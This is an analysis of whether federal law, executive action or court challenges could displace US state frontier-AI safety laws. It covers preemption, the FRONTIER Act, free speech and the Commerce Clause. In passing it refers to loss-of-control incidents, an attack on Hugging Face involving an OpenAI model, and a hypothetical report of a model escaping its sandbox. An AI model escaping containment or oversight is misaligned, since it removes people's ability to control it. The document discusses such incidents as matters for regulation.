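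| Giving the auditor access (Illinois, from 2028) | Remote queries, secure enclaves | Results from weights or user data that stay with the company | Possible for small models; difficult for the largest |

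## Could federal law or the courts displace the state laws?

Congress could displace the state laws by passing a statute, and a court could strike down parts of them as unconstitutional, but neither had done so by early December 2026. The Trump administration has attacked state AI laws with an executive order, a lawsuit and a proposed agency statement, but none of these has voided any part of SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill aimed at all three, so that it would leave stronger state laws in force.

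### How federal law overrides state law

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called *preemption*. In *express preemption*, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws are overridden. For example, a clause could bar states from requiring AI developers to report safety incidents. Judges then only have to decide what the clause covers.

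*Implied preemption* needs no such clause. One form is *conflict preemption*, which applies when a company can't obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law would obstruct Congress's goals. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of crash protection, so the Supreme Court rejected a state-law claim that Honda should have installed an airbag. The other form is *field preemption*, which applies when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state rules, as it has with the safety of nuclear power plants.

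All of these depend on a federal law, and Congress hasn't passed one on frontier AI. An executive order can't substitute for one, because it is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, but he can't repeal the state's law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush couldn't make Texas courts follow an international court's judgment, because Congress hadn't made that judgment binding. Agencies can preempt state law with regulations only if Congress has given them the power, as the Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986).

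### What the federal attempts have achieved

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have bound the states if Congress had passed it. The White House then turned to measures that don't need a vote in Congress.

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD funds for purposes other than building networks. BEAD is a federal programme that pays for internet connections, and Congress created it in 2021 without mentioning AI laws. A state that lost the funds would keep its AI law, and it could argue in court that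 only Congress can add such a condition.

The task force no longer exists separately. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced that it was merging the task force into a Super Intelligence Task Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* lists duties that concern prosecutions and civil enforcement over AI misuse, so challenges to state laws may now be a lower priority.

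In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework itself changed no law. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast reports that, under the proposal, federal regulation would implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The statement was still a proposal in late November. Even a final version would mainly explain how the FTC interprets existing law, and a judge could disagree.

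These measures didn't stop New York or Illinois. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the executive order, and its amendment a week after the White House framework. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 five days after the FTC's vote.

Federal pressure may have worked better in Utah, where Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill had passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026, calling the bill "unfixable" and saying it was "categorically opposed" to it. The bill then died in the Senate, though the letter had no legal force. The letter doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters, who chose him over a sitting state senator in June by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to bring the bill back.

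### Colorado: a test case without a ruling

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, rather than with catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version, which relies mainly on notices to the public, on 14 May 2026. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

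The lawsuits therefore set no precedent for or against state AI laws. They may have pushed Colorado to weaken its act, but legislators there already had doubts and had postponed it in 2025, before the federal task force existed. California's legislators have less reason to weaken SB 53, since even OpenAI has asked them to strengthen it.

The FTC's theory also fits the frontier laws poorly. To show a conflict, the FTC would have to explain how obeying a state law breaks or obstructs the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. A company that publishes a true account of its safety tests isn't deceiving anyone, and SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. States have also enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside the FTC for decades.

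No lawsuit seeking to overturn SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 appears to be public as of early December 2026. That could change once the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January. Courts will hear a challenge from a developer that has not yet been fined, as long as it faces a credible threat of enforcement.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The most direct threat to the state laws has come from Congress. On 4 June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter opposing the preemption, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would "weaponize" it in court.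 The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

The two sponsors came back on 23 July with a narrower bill, H.R. 9925. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from the state laws, including the 10^26 threshold, and often goes further. It sorts developers of frontier models by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

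- A *large* frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. It must publish and follow a framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire a yearly compliance auditor.
- A *very large* one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the department.

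The bill's spending test covers some companies that the state laws do not. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would count as large under the bill but not under the state laws, which require more than $500 million in revenue in a single year.

The IVO would report at least every six months, to the company and the department at the same time. It would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, whereas an Illinois auditor mostly checks whether the company followed its framework. It would have to recommend corrections for any failings. If models the IVO had verified later turned out not to be safe enough, the department would have to revoke its licence, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored. This would give an IVO a reason to be strict, although the company would still choose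 which licensed IVO to hire.

The standard the IVO would apply is weaker than it looks. Safeguards are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits a year and has a 0.1% yearly chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion a year (0.001 × $1 trillion), so on a simple reading the model passes, even though few people would knowingly accept that chance. The department could set a better method in its minimum requirements for assessments.

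The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. None of the three state laws gives officials such a power.

### What states would lose

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause.

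The word "new" is open to dispute. California could claim that SB 53 isn't new because it came first. A developer would reply that the clause also stops states from *enforcing* such laws, which would make little sense if it spared every existing law. Judges start with the text, and some would give little weight to a summary from a sponsor's office.

States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive, since it relies on such laws, covering unfair competition and public nuisance. States could also regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general who opted in could receive federal incident reports and sue for federal penalties. Whistleblower protection isn't one of the three barred areas, so most of California's and Illinois's rules on it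 should survive, though a company might challenge the internal reporting channels they require.

The bill's bar on state laws covers more models than the federal duties that would replace those laws. It protects anyone who builds an AI model, even one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, for which the bill imposes no duties. If a model below that threshold became dangerous, a state couldn't extend its reporting law to cover it. The Commerce Department couldn't cover it either, because the bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

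The bill would also leave a one-year gap in enforcement. Section 9 has no later start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the federal framework and audit duties would begin a year after that. During that year, a company could break a promise in its framework without a penalty under state or federal framework rules. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

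At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia objected that three years of preemption is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit comes from the June draft. His objection is stronger against the July bill, because its bar has no end date.

### Trahan's plan for a federal floor

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but not those that protect people more. Similarly, states may set a minimum wage above the federal one. Ted Lieu of California, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would also reject a bill that makes federal standards a ceiling and is drafting his own bill with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

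Minimum wages are easy to compare, but AI laws aren't. The table compares the state laws with the July bill.

| Subject | State laws | FRONTIER Act, July text | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 72 hours | The bill, compared with California |
| Loss of control that injures nobody | Generally not reportable | Reportable | The bill |
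| Compliance audit | Illinois only, yearly | Yearly | The bill, except in Illinois |
| Outside judgment of whether safeguards are adequate | None | At least every six months, for very large developers | The bill |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation; $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues | The bill, for most violations that last |
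| False statements about catastrophic risk | Banned in general, with a good-faith exception | Banned only in release reports, and only if the company knew | State laws |
| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | No section on it | State laws |

The July bill counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill dropped the whistleblower protections that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists in the June draft.

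If judges compared the laws clause by clause, a company might have to follow the federal rule on reporting incidents and the rule on false statements in California's SB 53. If they compared each law as a whole, all of SB 53 might be displaced because its incident rules are weaker, or all of it might survive because it protects whistleblowers. A clause-by-clause test would be better. The bill should also name who applies the test, because otherwise a judge would decide years after companies had to choose which rule to follow.

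### Where the bill stands after the elections

The July text is the only full version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan and Obernolte have published. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July and no further action as of September. Trahan hadn't released the full text of her revision by 29 November, so only an outline of the floor is available.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might advance the bill without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her revisions. The new version would reportedly also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

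Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two other bills, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would go furthest, requiring federal approval before a company could release an advanced model.

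Passing any of them will be hard. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives with full attendance, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. Trump has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and a floor would give him less than the single light standard he asked for.

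A federal floor would also weaken the bargain behind the July bill, in which companies would accept federal audits in return for relief from state rules. Companies have less reason to support federal rules if states can still add to them. The state laws will therefore probably remain in force through 2027, though another serious incident could change the votes.

### Could a developer win on free speech?

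The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. SB 53 requires developers to publish their views on how dangerous their models are and how they handle the danger. A developer could argue that these are contested opinions about the future, and that the state has no right to dictate which subjects developers must address.

Courts are more tolerant of laws that require people to disclose facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of their services, as long as the rule was reasonable and not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to apply that lenient test to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state services the clinics didn't provide, including abortion.

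The best precedents for a developer challenging a state law come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked part of a law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same year, it blocked a rule that online businesses assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful material. The second case closely resembles SB 53 because it also involved a company's written assessment of risk and its plans to reduce it. Confidential summaries to Cal OES might be open to the same challenge, since the court in *NetChoice* declined to exempt reports to the state just because the public wouldn't see them.

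California can reply that both of those laws concerned what people may say or read online, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 doesn't ask developers to judge anyone's opinions, and it lets them choose their own thresholds and wording. Much of what they must publish is factual, such as which tests they ran and whether outsiders took part. Even if a court applied its toughest test, *strict scrutiny*, preventing mass deaths would be a very strong reason for a law. The state would still have to show that it couldn't achieve that goal while compelling less speech.

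New York has a helpful precedent from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), that court used the *Zauderer* test to uphold a Vermont law requiring labels on lamps containing mercury.

A developer seems more likely to get part of a law struck down than the whole law. Judges could block the requirement to publish opinions about risk but leave incident reporting in place, because a report that a model escaped its sandbox on a particular date is plainly factual. Such a ruling would still weaken the law, because the state holds a company to the framework it publishes.

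### Do the laws burden interstate commerce too much?

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer from this that states may not interfere with that trade too much even when Congress hasn't acted, a rule called the *dormant Commerce Clause*. A developer could use this rule to challenge SB 53 because the law affects models used in every state.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were outside California. It rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically invalid because it changes how companies behave in other states. The ruling is a serious obstacle for anyone challenging SB 53, which treats Californian developers the same as others.

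The remaining argument is that the laws fail the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a state law is invalid if its burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefit. The cost of writing a framework and filing reports is small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. States can argue that the laws help avoid a disaster that would kill their own residents, although a challenger would say that the laws only produce paperwork.

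Contradictory state rules would give a developer a much better case. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck had to change its mudguards to drive legally through both states. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. Today's frontier laws don't contradict each other in this way, since a company that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

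### One rulebook or several?

Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said at the December debate that the aim should be a "harmonized national approach". He gave the example of online safety laws that make companies check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends mostly on his assumptions about growth. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is very weak evidence about the effect of preempting three laws that apply to a handful of rich companies.

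The state laws hardly form a patchwork at present, because a developer can comply with all of them by writing one framework in the detail New York requires, reporting every incident within 72 hours, and hiring an auditor for Illinois. Quarterly summaries for three states mean 12 filings a year, but the developer can send each state nearly the same document. It must also register and pay fees in two states. A federal register could remove this duplication without weakening any safety duty.

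The stronger argument for a national law is that state laws may diverge in the future, and complying with twenty frontier laws with different definitions would be a real burden. New York's office may write detailed rules, and other states may pass laws that don't copy California's. Fiefia's Utah bill, for instance, added child protection plans for some chatbots. In November, Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

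Fiefia defends state laws as "laboratories of democracy". This argument is weaker than usual here because the three states copied each other so closely that they are mostly running the same experiment. All three also use a definition of an incident that did not cover the Hugging Face attack. But Illinois will test the yearly audit, and Congress could learn from it before imposing audits nationwide. The state laws are also the only American laws on frontier safety, and they can be improved.

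Catastrophic risk is in principle a better subject for federal law than for state law, since a cyberattack or a virus won't stop at a state border. Fiefia agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. This seems right, and it suggests building a federal system that works before deciding which state rules it has made unnecessary, whereas the July bill would remove the state rules first.

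### Working under uncertainty

Nobody appears to have measured what this uncertainty costs, but it already affects several decisions. New York and Illinois have to prepare for January, and some of the money they spend will be wasted if Congress later takes over. But an office that waited for Congress would have nobody ready to read an incident report. The states can limit the loss by hiring people with general skills and using common electronic forms, which a federal agency could also adopt.

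Neither the executive order nor the FTC's proposal gives companies permission to ignore state law. A developer that stopped complying and later lost its preemption argument in court could owe penalties for the violations it committed in the meantime.

Auditors face a harder choice. Suppose a firm would have to spend $2 million on staff and training in 2027 to earn $3 million from Illinois audits. If federal preemption would eliminate all of that revenue, the investment is worthwhile only if the firm thinks the Illinois requirement has more than a two-thirds chance of surviving. However, the July bill contains its own yearly audit, with wording close to the Illinois clause, so preemption would probably move the work to federal law rather than end it. The greater risk is that the rules on who qualifies as an auditor will change. A firm that meets California's criteria for IVOs might fail the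 Commerce Department's test of independence from the AI industry.

Demand for auditors is growing even though no mandate is in force. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Companies may therefore sign contracts before any state or federal agency has published criteria for a good auditor. Kalkar and colleagues worry that "momentum is outpacing design" in the market as a whole.

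Investment in verification makes the most sense for capabilities that would be needed under every likely law. Secure logs, staff who can test models, and methods for sampling a company's records would be useful under SB 315, the FRONTIER Act or a voluntary agreement. A product built around the exact wording of one state's form is a much riskier investment.
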